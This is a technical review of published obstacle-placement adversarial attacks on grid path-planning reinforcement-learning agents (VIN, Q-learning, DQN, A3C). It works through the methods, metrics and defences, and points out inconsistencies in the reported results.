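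These errors are probably small. At a failure rate of 3%, the VIN would have failed on about 150 of the original maps. Even if all 150 were in the unreached class, removing them would leave 1,482 unreached paths on 4,850 maps, or 31%.

Collisions could shift the figure in the other direction. Wang and colleagues check only the coordinates of the paths, so a path that cuts through a wall and ends at the goal would count as an arrival unless the planning code stops a run at the first collision.

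Wang and colleagues also report no test of whether the attacked maps were still solvable. The distance rules should have kept nearly all of them solvable, but some obstacles may have stood on the old path, and in a narrow passage one could block the only route. A breadth-first search would show whether a path remained. It would be needed only for the 1,632 maps where the VIN failed to reach the goal, because a path must exist wherever the VIN arrived without a collision.

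### An arch and a zigzag

The definitions of fork and detour also don't cover every pair of paths. A pair that is more than four cells apart vertically but not horizontally, or the reverse, belongs to neither class. Sometimes one of these distances is undefined, because the differing parts of the paths share no row or no column.

In the two invented examples below, the original path runs straight from S to G in 12 moves and stays open after the attack. The planner can move diagonally. The drawings leave out the obstacles, and the letter o marks cells that only the original path uses.

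```
 Arch
 . . . . . . * . . . . . .
 . . . . . * . * . . . . .
 . . . . * . . . * . . . .
 . . . * . . . . . * . . .
 . . * . . . . . . . * . .
 . * . . . . . . . . . * .
 S o o o o o o o o o o o G

 Zigzag
 . . . > > > > > > > > . .
 . . < < < < < < < . . > .
 S > > > > > > > > > o o G
```

The arch takes 12 moves, the same as the original path. Its vertical gap is 6 and it has no horizontal gap, so it is neither a fork nor a detour. If one large gap were enough to make a path a fork, the arch would be a fork and the attack would count as a success, even though the path did not get longer.

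The zigzag takes 26 moves, more than twice as many as the original. Its vertical gap is only 2 and it has no horizontal gap, so it is closest to the detour class, and the attack would count as a failure.

### Standard distances between paths

Several standard measures for comparing the tracks of vehicles or animals avoid this gap in the definitions. *Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Similarity Measures* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveys 25 such measures. Wang and colleagues mention Hausdorff distance, Fréchet distance and dynamic time warping but reject them as too slow.

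The Hausdorff distance between two paths is the largest distance from any cell on either path to the nearest cell on the other. It does not depend on the order in which the planner visits the cells.

The Fréchet distance takes order into account. A person walks along one path and a dog along the other. Both can wait but neither can turn back, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish. On a grid they jump from cell to cell, and *Computing Similarity between a Pair of Trajectories* (2013) replaces them with two frogs hopping between stones. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between cell $i$ of one path and cell $j$ of the other, the leash needed to get that far is

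$$F(i,j)=\max\{d(i,j),\ \min[F(i-1,j),\,F(i,j-1),\,F(i-1,j-1)]\}.$$

Dynamic time warping adds up the leash lengths instead of keeping the longest:

$$D(i,j)=d(i,j)+\min[D(i-1,j),\,D(i,j-1),\,D(i-1,j-1)].$$

With straight-line distances between cells, the two examples come out as follows.

| Measure | Arch | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff distance | 6 | 2 |
| Fréchet distance | 6 | 4 |
| Dynamic time warping | 36 | 41.3 |
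| Extra moves | 0 | 14 |

On the arch, the best plan is to walk side by side. The leash grows from 0 to 6 and shrinks again, so the longest leash is 6 and the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 36.

No cell on the zigzag is more than 2 away from the old path, so the Hausdorff distance is 2. But the dog runs nine columns to the right, comes back to column 2 and heads right again. The person on the straight path can't turn back, so they do best to wait at column 5, which requires a leash of 4 when the dog is at column 9.

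Only dynamic time warping ranks the zigzag as the bigger change, and it doesn't do so reliably. An arch 20 moves long and 10 cells high would score 100 even though the planner wasted no moves. All three metrics measure how far a path has moved, not how much worse it has become. Planner excess measures the latter directly. It is 0 for the arch and 14 for the zigzag, because the 12-move path is still open in both cases.

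These measures are fast enough for maps of this size. According to Hu and colleagues, the computing time for each of the three grows with the product of the two path lengths. A pair of 30-cell paths requires about 900 distance calculations, and all the forks and detours together require about 1.2 million, which takes a few seconds.

Straight-line distance has another drawback on a map with walls, since two cells on opposite sides of a wall can be close together and a long walk apart. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, suggest using the shortest walking distance instead. They also turn the total into a score between 0 and 1,

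$$\text{nDTW}(R,Q)=\exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\,d_{th}}\right),$$

where $R$ is the reference path, $|R|$ its number of points, $Q$ the path the agent took, and $d_{th}$ the distance from the goal within which a run counts as successful. Dividing by the length of the path makes scores from maps of different sizes easier to compare, which a fixed threshold of four cells does not. A stricter version, SDTW, gives zero to any run that misses the goal. Both scores still appear among the standard measures in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

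Ilharco and colleagues asked nine people to suppose they had told a robot to follow a given route, and to rank the paths it might take in order of preference. The researchers' score agreed with the human ranking better than the maximum deviation from the route did in 253 of 265 comparisons. But those people were judging how well a robot followed an instruction, and a VIN is not instructed to keep to its old path.

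### Similar tests on robots

Robot testers now use the same kind of before-and-after comparison without training a classifier. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, studied simulated robot arms whose controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one test they added an object that was not in the way and used the Fréchet distance to check that the arm's path stayed nearly the same. In others they changed the lighting, the wording of the instruction or the position of the target. They started only from runs where the robot had completed its task, so any failure after the change was new.

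Across 9,320 altered runs, they compared these path checks with a plain check of whether the robot had completed the task:

| Path tolerance | Flagged by path check only | Flagged by task check only | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

The number of runs that only the path check flagged fell by three quarters as the tolerance rose from 0.1 to 0.3 metres. The tolerances came from the spread of distances in a preliminary analysis, with the strictest near the 20th percentile, so many violations at that level were almost guaranteed. Valle and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a possible fault, not a proven one, and the same caution should apply to Wang and colleagues' forks.

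Comparing the lengths of routes can prove more than comparing their shapes. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) look for pairs of runs that no optimal planner could produce. In one of their examples, a simulated household robot took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when they added a stop on the way. An extra stop can't shorten the best route, so the 367-step route was not the best one.

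The same reasoning applies to an added obstacle. If a VIN's path gets shorter after the attack, its original path was too long, and the tester can tell this without computing the shortest path on either map. Wang and colleagues' program would label such a pair of paths a fork or a detour, but neither label would show that the original path was at fault.

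## Using action values to place obstacles against Q-learning and DQN

The distance rules use only the planner's path. In 2018, the same laboratory presented two white-box attacks that also use the planner's Q-values. Xiang, Niu and colleagues targeted tabular Q-learning in *A PCA-Based Model to Predict Adversarial Examples on Q-Learning of Path Finding* (2018), and Bai and colleagues targeted a DQN. Both conference papers are hard to obtain, so the formulas and results given here for both attacks come from the open 2019 survey by Chen and colleagues, including Xiang.

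### Four factors for a Q-learning agent

Xiang and colleagues give each candidate cell a score based on its position relative to a "key point" $k$. Chen and colleagues don't define the key point, but they call the attack "start point-based" and list the start among its inputs, so $k$ is probably the start or a cell near it. A "key vector" runs from $k$ to a second point $k'$. Let $a$ be the candidate cell, $t$ the goal and $Z$ the agent's original path, with subscripts $r$ and $c$ for rows and columns. The score combines four factors:

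- Position along the key vector. The attacker marks points at a regular spacing $d'$ along the vector, $e_i=k+i\,d'\,(k'-k)/\lVert k'-k\rVert$. Obstacles on the vector are more likely to succeed.
- Distance to the key point, $d_1(a)=|a_r-k_r|+|a_c-k_c|$. Closer obstacles interfere more.
- Distance to the path, $d_2(a)=\min_{z\in Z}\left(|a_r-z_r|+|a_c-z_c|\right)$. Here too, closer obstacles interfere more.
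- The angle $\theta(a)$ at the key point between the direction of the candidate cell and the direction of the goal.

Both distances count moves up, down, left and right, which suits an agent that can't move diagonally. The score is a weighted sum,

$$p(a)=\omega_1 e(a)+\omega_2 d_1'(a)+\omega_3 d_2'(a)+\omega_4\theta'(a),$$

where $e(a)$ is the value of the first factor and the primes presumably mark rescaled values. The attacker predicts that the ten highest-scoring cells will interfere with the agent. On a 28-by-28 map, that is 1.3% of the cells.

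All four factors are geometric. The Q-values probably affect the attack only through the agent's path and perhaps the choice of key points, so the attack is closer to the distance rules than one would expect of an attack labeled white-box.

### Weights from principal component analysis

The main difference from the distance rules is where the weights come from. Xiang and colleagues computed them with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarizing a table of measurements. In this case the table would have a row for each cell and a column for each factor. PCA looks for the weights, with squares that add up to 1, that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible from row to row:

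$$\max_{\lVert\omega\rVert=1}\ \operatorname{Var}\left(\omega_1x_1+\omega_2x_2+\omega_3x_3+\omega_4x_4\right).$$

The resulting sum is the first principal component, which keeps as much of the variation between cells as a single weighted sum of the four numbers can. Chen and colleagues don't specify how Xiang and colleagues derived the weights from the components, but the simplest way is to use the weights of the first component.

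This calculation never uses the outcome of an attack. Suppose all four factors have the same spread, and the first three have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but none with the angle. The correlation among the first three is plausible because cells near the key point also tend to be near the path. The first component then gives those three factors weights of 0.58 each and the angle a weight of zero, and it accounts for half of the total variance. The score would therefore ignore the angle even if the angle alone decided whether an obstacle worked.

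Jolliffe (1982) warned of a similar mistake in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*. The paper gives four examples to show that components with little variance can be as important for predicting an outcome as components with a lot of variance, although many people believed they were rarely useful.

PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the weights, because reversing all four doesn't change the variance, so someone has to decide which end of the scale is dangerous.

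Xiang and colleagues must have tried out obstacles to measure how good their predictions were, so they could have fitted the weights to some of the results and tested them on the rest. PCA does have the advantage that weights computed without the outcomes can't overfit them. If all four factors are related to the outcomes in the expected direction, even crude weights may rank the cells fairly well.

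### What 70% precision means

Chen and colleagues report that the model's precision reached 70% on 28-by-28 maps with suitable parameters and a guaranteed level of recall. Precision is the share of predicted cells that interfere, so about seven of its ten predictions would be correct. They give no figure for recall, the share of all interfering cells that the model finds. Ten predictions can find only a small share of these cells on a map that has many. If 40 cells could interfere, seven correct predictions would find 17.5% of them.

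A 70% hit rate is impressive if 10% of the cells beside the path would interfere, but much less so if 60% would. The survey includes no such baseline. The phrase "with the proper parameter setting" also leaves it unclear whether the researchers chose the parameters on the test maps, which would make the figure too high.

### Boundaries between best moves in a DQN

Bai and colleagues made more direct use of the Q-values. They first used a DQN to find the best path on a map and then looked for patterns in its values. Each cell $P$ has four Q-values, one per move, and $f(P)$ is the move with the highest. A cell is on a boundary if at least one of its four neighbours has a different best move:

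$$\varphi(P)=\text{true if } f(P)\neq f(P') \text{ for some neighbour } P'.$$

They also computed the gap between two of the moves,

$$\Delta Q(P)=\left|Q(P,\text{down})-Q(P,\text{right})\right|,$$

and took the 3% of cells with the smallest gaps. The suspects are the cells that are both on a boundary and in that 3%. Bai and colleagues used maps of 16 by 16 and 17 by 17 cells, where 3% is about eight cells.

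This invented example uses an open 4-by-4 map with the start in A1 and the goal in D4. Reaching the goal earns 100, every other move earns 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. Each entry is the Q-value of right minus the Q-value of down. The planner goes right where the entry is positive and down where it is negative.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −8 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.2 | −3.0 | −9 |
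| C | +3.5 | −0.6 | −4.0 | −10 |
| D | +8 | +9 | +10 | goal |

The planner's path is A1, A2, B2, B3, C3, D3, D4. Three percent of 16 cells is less than one cell, so the attacker instead takes the three cells with the smallest gaps, which are B2, B1 and C2. The planner goes right in B1 and in all of its neighbours, so B1 is not on a boundary and the attacker discards it. B2 and C2 remain as suspects.

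With exact Q-values, right and down would have equal values in all nine cells of rows A to C and columns 1 to 3, because both moves lead to the goal equally fast. The boundary through B2 and C2 is therefore an artifact of training. Blocking B2 still leaves 8 of the 20 shortest routes open, so the shortest-path increase is zero.

Comparing the Q-values of right and down makes sense if the start is in the top left and the goal is in the bottom right, but it limits the method. Where the best move is up, the gap is between two inferior moves and doesn't measure how firm the planner's choice is. If walls block both right and down, their values may be nearly equal, so the cell can look fragile when it isn't. The difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values would work on any map.

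### Why a small gap marks a fragile choice

If a planner always takes the highest-valued move, its choice depends only on the order of its Q-values. If each value is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the order of two moves can't reverse unless the gap between them is $2\varepsilon$ or less. Errors of slightly more than 0.1 in each value are enough to change the move in B2, whereas in C4 the errors would have to reach 5.

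*Solving reward-collecting problems with UAVs* shows how much can depend on one entry.

In that 2021 paper, a Q-learning agent had to collect a reward and cross a 5-by-5 grid without being caught by an opponent that moved predictably. The learned Q-table gave an optimal path in half of the runs, and in the rest, changing a single Q-value would have made the path optimal.

However, changing a planner's choice may not do much harm, even where it is easy. If the Q-values are correct, a planner that takes the second-best move once and acts optimally afterwards loses exactly the gap between the two moves' Q-values. The planner is easiest to mislead where this gap is smallest, so a single mistake there also does the least harm. Serious harm requires another factor, such as a wrong estimate that hides a dead end or a loop that makes the planner repeat a small mistake many times.

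This reasoning also doesn't match the attack. Bai and colleagues put the obstacle in the fragile cell itself, so the planner can no longer enter it and the choice of action there no longer matters. Any harm has to come through the neighbouring cells, whose values depended on the blocked one.

In the 4-by-4 example, suppose the Q-values in A2 are 66.0 for down and 64.5 for right, and the attacker blocks B2. The planner tries to go down and stays in A2. If it is still learning with $\alpha=0.5$, the new estimate for down is 0.9 × 66.0 = 59.4, and the table entry falls halfway to that estimate, to 62.7. This is below the value for right, so the planner moves to A3 and follows its old values to the goal. It wastes only one move because the two Q-values in A2 were close.

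A DQN may recover less neatly, because one network produces all the Q-values and correcting one cell can disturb others.

### Bends in the value curve

Bai and colleagues' second rule looks at how the highest Q-value changes along the path. They treat each cell as a point in three dimensions, with the Q-value as its height, and join successive points with straight segments. For segments with direction vectors $s_1$ and $s_2$, the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

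$$\cos\theta=\frac{|s_1\cdot s_2|}{|s_1||s_2|}.$$

The suspected weak points are the cells whose angles are in the top 1%, on the assumption that the planner is more vulnerable where its values change sharply from one cell to the next.

If the highest Q-value rises by 2 on one move to the right and by 12 on the next, the vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 12), and the angle between them is about 22°. Dividing every reward by 100 reduces the rises to 0.02 and 0.12, which shrinks the angle to less than 6°, although the best path stays the same.

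Corners in the path are affected even more. A right-angled turn gives an angle of 89° if the value rises by 0.1 on each move, but only 8° if it rises by 10. The rule mostly finds corners when rewards are small and uneven steps in value when they are larger. A tester would have to put the Q-values on a fixed scale before comparing angles between maps.

### Seven candidate cells

Chen and colleagues list seven candidates from a single map, all of them on a boundary. Six turned out to be real interference points.

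| Cell | Highest Q-value | Gap | On the path | Angle (rank) | Interfered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,5) | 90.22 | 0.020 | yes | 74° | yes |
| (4,10) | 140.77 | 0.162 | no | none | yes |
| (2,3) | 60.91 | 0.221 | yes | 75° | yes |
| (3,4) | 71.44 | 0.320 | yes | 69° (3) | yes |
| (5,6) | 109.00 | 0.360 | yes | 84° (1) | yes |
| (0,2) | 48.46 | 0.465 | yes | 71° | yes |
| (6,7) | 126.34 | 0.699 | yes | 77° (2) | no |

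The only failure is in the row with the largest gap, as the first rule predicts, but a single failure would fall in that row by chance one time in seven. The pattern also disappears when gaps are measured as a share of the highest Q-value, because the largest gap is then in (0,2), where the obstacle did interfere.

The table doesn't support the angle rule. One of the three cells with a ranked angle failed, while all four of the others worked. The ranks also don't match the angles, because 69° is ranked third while 75°, 74° and 71° have no rank. The angles are surprisingly large for a curve this steep. If the path goes only right and down, the highest Q-value rises by roughly 4 to 9 per move between the listed path cells, and angles of about 70° or more would require a nearly flat step beside each of these cells. A single segment that rises by 4 to 9 per move makes an angle of 76° to 84° with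 the horizontal, so the table may list the steepness of segments instead of the angles between them.

Six out of seven is 86%, but even if the cells were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to almost 100%. The table also contains no cells that the rules rejected, so it can't show that cells with small gaps are worse places for an obstacle than other cells on or near the path.

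### Slower learning

Two rows of the table indicate that the planner kept learning after the attack. If a planner knows only its position, has stopped learning and always takes the highest-valued move, an obstacle always stops it when placed on its path and can't affect it otherwise. But the obstacle in (4,10) interfered from off the path, and the one in (6,7) did not interfere despite being on it. The same argument applies to Xiang and colleagues' attack, which would need no score against such a planner because an obstacle in any cell on the path would stop it.

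The obstacle is a real part of the map, so every collision gives the planner correct information about it. This explains why the DQN eventually found a path despite the obstacle, and why Bai and colleagues' predictions, as Chen and colleagues report, became less accurate as training went on. A Q-learning table will eventually reach the right values for the attacked map if the agent keeps trying every move in every cell and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace. A DQN has no such guarantee, but this one evidently learned enough to get around the obstacle.

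The accuracy therefore depends on when the tester stops training. Suppose a DQN needs 300 practice runs to learn the original map, and five different obstacles raise that to 310, 350, 420, 600 and 900. A tester who stops after 320 runs will count four of the five as successful attacks. The count falls to two after 500 runs and zero after 1,000. The number of extra practice runs each obstacle causes would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on a cutoff.

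Some of those extra runs may not indicate a weakness in the planner. An obstacle that lengthens the best route also makes it slower to learn, because the goal's reward has to spread back through more cells. A fair test would compare the chosen cells with random ones that lengthen the shortest path by the same amount. It would also repeat the training several times, because random exploration makes a DQN learn faster in some training runs than in others.

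How the second round of training begins also matters. The DQN must first learn the original map, because the attacker needs its Q-values to choose a cell. If the DQN then continues from the same weights, its old Q-values can mislead it, and its replay memory may still contain moves through the newly blocked cell. If it starts from scratch, any delay comes from the attacked map alone. Chen and colleagues don't specify which approach Bai and colleagues used.

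Later surveys class the DQN attack as a training-time attack but differ on how much it achieves. Ilahi and colleagues say it keeps the agent from learning an optimal solution. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Attack, Defense and Related Security Analysis*, say it slows the search for the best path, which the agent still finds with more training. The second description fits the reported fall in accuracy better. Both surveys also class the A3C attack as a training-time attack, although Chen and colleagues tested it on an agent that had already trained on the original map.

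Attacks that falsify what a learner receives can do more lasting damage than a real obstacle, because further training gives the learner more false information instead of more accurate information about the map. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, altered a DQN's inputs during training. The attacker first trains a policy with a harmful goal and builds a copy of the target network. At each step, the attacker uses the copy to find a small change to the input that makes the harmful policy's move look best.

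Even falsifying an agent's inputs doesn't always defeat it. Ilahi and colleagues cite tests on a simulated pole-balancing task in which a DQN recovered when the attacker disturbed its inputs with a probability of 20% or 40%, but not at 80% or 100%.

A planner that relearns one attacked map may still fail on the next. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained with a static obstacle averaged 0% robustness to random obstacles over ten random seeds. A DQN that eventually gets past Bai and colleagues' obstacle may likewise have learned only where that obstacle is.

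## Placing walls across the steepest rise in value against A3C

An A3C agent estimates state values but not Q-values, so Chen and colleagues based their 2018 attack on state values. They first added baffles by trial and error to maps that a trained agent could already cross, and found that the baffles that worked all lay in one strip of the map. They then drew a contour map of the agent's value for every cell and found that the line along which the values rose fastest ran along that strip. They concluded that an attacker should put baffles across this line.

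The contour map also indicates what the agent receives as input. Chen and colleagues mention only local information, such as which directions are open. An agent with only that information and no memory would have to give the same value to every open cell with no obstacles next to it. But this agent's values rose from the start to the goal, so it must also have received its position or something equivalent. The values are therefore specific to the cells of one map, and the agent may simply have memorized a route through it.

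### From state values to a gradient band

The attacker first turns the landscape of values upside down, $V'(x,y)=V_{\max}-V(x,y)$, so that the goal becomes the lowest point. Gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps downhill, then traces a line across the map:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha_x\frac{\partial V'}{\partial x},\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k-\alpha_y\frac{\partial V'}{\partial y}.$$

At each point, the attacker picks the step sizes $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ that lower $V'$ the most, and stops when a step barely lowers it. Because the two step sizes can differ, the line may not follow the steepest direction. For example, if both slopes are 1, the steepest way down is diagonal, but step sizes of 2 and 1 move the point two columns for every row.

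Next, the attacker fits a polynomial $P(x)=a_0+a_1x+\dots+a_mx^m$ to the points $(x_i,y_i)$ on this line by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that minimize

$$\sum_i\left[y_i-P(x_i)\right]^2.$$

Chen and colleagues don't give the degree $m$. A polynomial has only one height per column, so it can't follow a line that runs straight up a column or doubles back around an obstacle. On such maps, the baffles go across a smoothed curve that may be some distance from the steepest rise.

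The attacker then widens the curve into a band. For a point $(o_x,o_y)$ on the edge of an obstacle, the nearest point $(g_x,g_y)$ on the curve is the one where the line between them meets the curve at a right angle:

$$g_y=P(g_x),\qquad (o_x-g_x)+(o_y-g_y)\,P'(g_x)=0.$$

Having found the nearest obstacle point on each side, the attacker shifts the curve up by $U$ to pass through one of them and shifts it down to pass through the other, which gives a negative offset $L$. The "gradient band" is the area in between,

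$$P(x)+L<y<P(x)+U.$$

If there are obstacles on only one side, the other edge of the band goes through a corner of the map.

The band is meant to be free of obstacles, but it may contain some when the curve bends, because the attacker measures distances at a right angle to the curve but shifts the curve vertically. For example, the curve must shift up about 3.2 cells to reach an obstacle 1 cell away from a stretch with a slope of 3. If another obstacle is 2 cells above a flat stretch, the same shift leaves it inside the band.

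Finally, the attacker takes each row and column in turn and places a baffle where that row or column crosses the band. Chen and colleagues count $2(N-1)$ candidates on an $N$ by $N$ map, or 18 on a 10-by-10 map and 198 on a 100-by-100 map. They then run the trained agent on each attacked map to find which baffles work.

### A baffle on a 10-by-10 map

In this invented example, $x$ counts columns from the left and $y$ counts rows from the bottom, both starting at 0. The values rise fastest along the diagonal from S to G, so $P(x)=x$. The # cells are original obstacles, and the B cells are the baffle for column 5.

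```
 . . . . . . . . . G
 . . . . . . . . . .
 . . # # . B . . . .
 . . # # . B . . . .
 . . . . . B . . . .
 . . . . . B # # . .
 . . . . . . # # . .
 . . . . . . . . . .
 . . . . . . . . . .
 S . . . . . . . . .
```

The nearest obstacle cell above the diagonal is (3,6), at a distance of 2.1, and the nearest one below it is (6,4), at a distance of 1.4. Shifting the diagonal to pass through these cells gives $U=3$ and $L=-2$. In column 5 the band lies between heights 3 and 8, so the baffle fills the four cells from (5,4) to (5,7).

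An agent that has learned to alternate between right and up crosses the original map in 18 moves. On the attacked map it reaches (4,4), tries to go right and hits the baffle. If the agent can't move diagonally, the shortest route still takes 18 moves, for instance along the bottom row and up the right-hand side. The shortest-path increase is then zero, and any delay is planner excess.

The baffle also joins the obstacle to its right. An agent in (5,3) could go up before the attack, but now both up and right are blocked. Because the edges of the band run through existing obstacles, a baffle that fills the band can easily turn a gap into a dead end. On a crowded map, it could close the last free path.

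### The attack score

Chen and colleagues score each attack with

$$F=w_1\max(0,\,T-\varepsilon)+w_2\,d,$$

where $T$ is the time the run takes, $\varepsilon$ is a threshold for normal runs, and $d$ is the straight-line distance from the agent's final position to the goal. An attack succeeds if $F$ is greater than zero. They consider a failure to arrive worse than a delay, so they make $w_2$ larger than $w_1$, with the two weights adding up to 1.

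The paper doesn't give the weights or the threshold, but we can work them out from its table of 16 sample attacks. Three runs reached the goal late, after 85, 94 and 109 seconds, with scores of 13.75, 16.00 and 19.75. From each of these runs to the next, the score rises by 0.25 per extra second, so $w_1=0.25$ and $w_2=0.75$. The 94-second run's score of 16.00 then corresponds to 64 seconds over the threshold, so $\varepsilon=30$ seconds.

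With these values, a late arrival can outscore a run that never arrived:

| Map | Final position | Time | Time term | Distance term | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | goal | 94 s | 16.00 | 0 | 16.00 |
| B | (17,9) | limit | 5.00 | 7.65 | 12.65 |
| C | goal | 85 s | 13.75 | 0 | 13.75 |
| C | (16,16) | limit | 5.00 | 3.18 | 8.18 |
| D | goal | 109 s | 19.75 | 0 | 19.75 |
| D | (6,0) | limit | 0 | 17.27 | 17.27 |

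On map D, one attack left the agent at (6,0), 23 cells from the goal at (19,19), yet it has a lower score than the attack that only delayed the agent, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues intended.

The time terms for the failed runs explain the reversal. The table lists only "T max" as the time for these runs, so their time term has to be inferred by subtracting the distance term from the score. It is 5 on maps B and C, which implies a time limit of 50 seconds, but other runs on those maps arrived after 94 and 85 seconds. On map D it is 0, which implies a limit of 30 seconds or less, but one run there arrived after 109 seconds. The same weights fit 11 of the 12 failed runs in the table, with a time term of either 5 or 0. If the limit were at least as long as the slowest arrival, every failed run would score higher than every late one. The formula therefore works as intended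 if the time limit is consistent, but the published scores don't seem to have used a consistent one.

These problems don't affect the success rate, because any score above zero counts, but the time threshold does. On a 20-by-20 map, one sample run took 8 seconds despite the added baffle. A corner-to-corner route on a 100-by-100 map is about five times as long and would take about 42 seconds at the same speed. With a fixed threshold of 30 seconds, the agent would fail the test even without a baffle. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they raised the threshold for larger maps. Counting moves instead of seconds would also have made the results independent of the computer's speed.

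Of the 15 successful attacks in the sample, 12 prevented the agent from arriving and 3 delayed it. Chen and colleagues don't give this breakdown for their main experiment, where it would matter more.

### Results on ten sizes of map

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 random maps at each of ten sizes, 10,000 in all. They report the average share of candidate baffles that succeeded:

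| Map size | Candidates per map | Success rate | Same rate as a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 18 | 94.44% | 17 of 18 |
| 20 by 20 | 38 | 96.59% | none |
| 30 by 30 | 58 | 94.83% | 55 of 58 |
| 40 by 40 | 78 | 95.15% | none |
| 50 by 50 | 98 | 94.90% | 93 of 98 |
| 60 by 60 | 118 | 93.22% | 110 of 118 |
| 70 by 70 | 138 | 93.48% | 129 of 138 |
| 80 by 80 | 158 | 92.77% | none |
| 90 by 90 | 178 | 92.70% | 165 of 178 |
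| 100 by 100 | 198 | 91.91% | none |

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows that six of the ten rates are exactly what a single map could produce. An average over 1,000 maps could take almost any value, so it would rarely match one of these fractions. At 10 by 10, the possible results for one map are 5.56 percentage points apart, so only about one two-decimal figure in 556 would match. Six matches out of ten are far too many to be a coincidence.

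Chen and colleagues also plot rates for 1,000 maps at each size, so the table may show the result for a typical map instead of the average. If it does, the slight fall in success on larger maps could reflect which maps they picked. Even so, all ten rates are above 90%, and only very unusual maps would produce such rates if the attack usually failed.

Chen and colleagues' 2019 survey correctly gives the lowest rate as 91.91%, or about one failure in 12 attempts. Ilahi and colleagues misquote it as 99.91%, which would mean about one failure in 1,100.

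The baffles that failed were close to the start or the goal. This agrees with the earlier rule that obstacles near the goal do less to change a VIN's path. It also suggests that a place's vulnerability doesn't depend mainly on how steeply the value rises there. If it did, baffles near the goal would work best, because with a reward only at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the value rises by 0.1 on the step from two moves away to one move away, but by only 0.02 at a distance of 17 moves. The method uses only the direction of the rise, so it treats steep and shallow rises alike.

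### What a random baffle would do

Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often baffles of the same length would work at random places on the map, so the success rates don't show that the gradient band is a better place for them.

Wang and Liu (2025) show the need for such a control in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. They trained agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks carry onions to a pot and serve soup. Each agent controlled both cooks. Before the game started, an attacker could make up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The attacker chose the changes by using the network's gradients to estimate how much each one would lower the probability of the agent's usual moves. For comparison, Wang and Liu also made random changes of the same kinds.

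Across six kitchen layouts, agents with some additional ordinary training scored 374 points on average in an unchanged kitchen. The attacker's chosen changes reduced this to 18, a fall of 95%, but random changes reduced it to 46, a fall of 88%. The random control makes it possible to see that most of the effect came from the agents' inability to cope with any unfamiliar object, rather than from the attacker's choices.

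A3C agents that each trained on one clean map may have had the same weakness. The results are some evidence of this, since the candidates cover successive rows and columns along the band and more than nine in ten work. The exact position along the band evidently matters little except near the ends.

The attack may work because it puts a wall across the agent's normal path. A well-trained agent usually moves towards higher values, so the line of steepest rise probably runs close to that path. If that is the reason, an attacker could watch one run and wouldn't need the values. To check this, a tester could compare walls across the path with walls across the steepest line on maps where the two are far apart. Walls of the same length placed away from both would serve as the random control.

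The attack also doesn't check that a map is still solvable after the baffles are added. Chen and colleagues rely on the Q-learning agent that got around their baffles, but they don't say how many maps they tried it on. Its success also doesn't show how much longer the best path became. Their work on defence provides stronger evidence that most of the attacked maps were solvable.

### Retraining on one attacked map

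Adversarial training usually means training a system on many examples of an attack so that it learns to withstand it. Chen and colleagues tried this with a single example. They randomly picked one map on which the attack had succeeded, retrained the agent on it, and ran the retrained agent on the other attacked maps on which the original agent had failed. They counted an attack as neutralized if its score fell to zero, which requires the agent to reach the goal within the time threshold.

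They compared this defence with full adversarial training and with gradient regularization, which trains a network so that small changes in its input have little effect on its output.

| Defence | Attacks neutralized | Training time, 10 by 10 | Training time, 100 by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacked map | 95.50% | 256 s | 1,456 s |
| Full adversarial training | 96.54% | 984 s | 32,259 s |
| Gradient regularization | 83.67% | not given | not given |

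Training on one map was almost as effective as full adversarial training and much faster, taking 24 minutes instead of nine hours on the largest maps. Gradient regularization was a weaker alternative from the start, because a new wall switches a direction from open to closed rather than making a small change to the agent's input.

The published figures for this defence are slightly inconsistent. The rates for the ten map sizes average 95.33%, not the reported 95.50%. Chen and colleagues also give 93.89% as the lowest rate, their figure for 100-by-100 maps, but their table lists 93.02% for 70-by-70 maps.

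Several of these rates again look like results from single maps. At sizes 30, 50, 60 and 70, they match 53 of 55, 89 of 93, 104 of 110 and 120 of 129, where the second number in each pair is the count of successful attacks in the earlier table. In their analysis of failures at 20 by 20, Chen and colleagues found two baffles that didn't work, which leaves 36 that did, and only one that still worked after retraining. Retraining therefore neutralized 35 of 36, or 97.22%, the same rate as in their table.

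The training times make it even harder to believe that every rate is an average over 1,000 maps. At the reported speeds, full adversarial training on 1,000 maps of each size would take about four years on one computer, and the only machine the paper describes is a desktop with 8 GB of memory.

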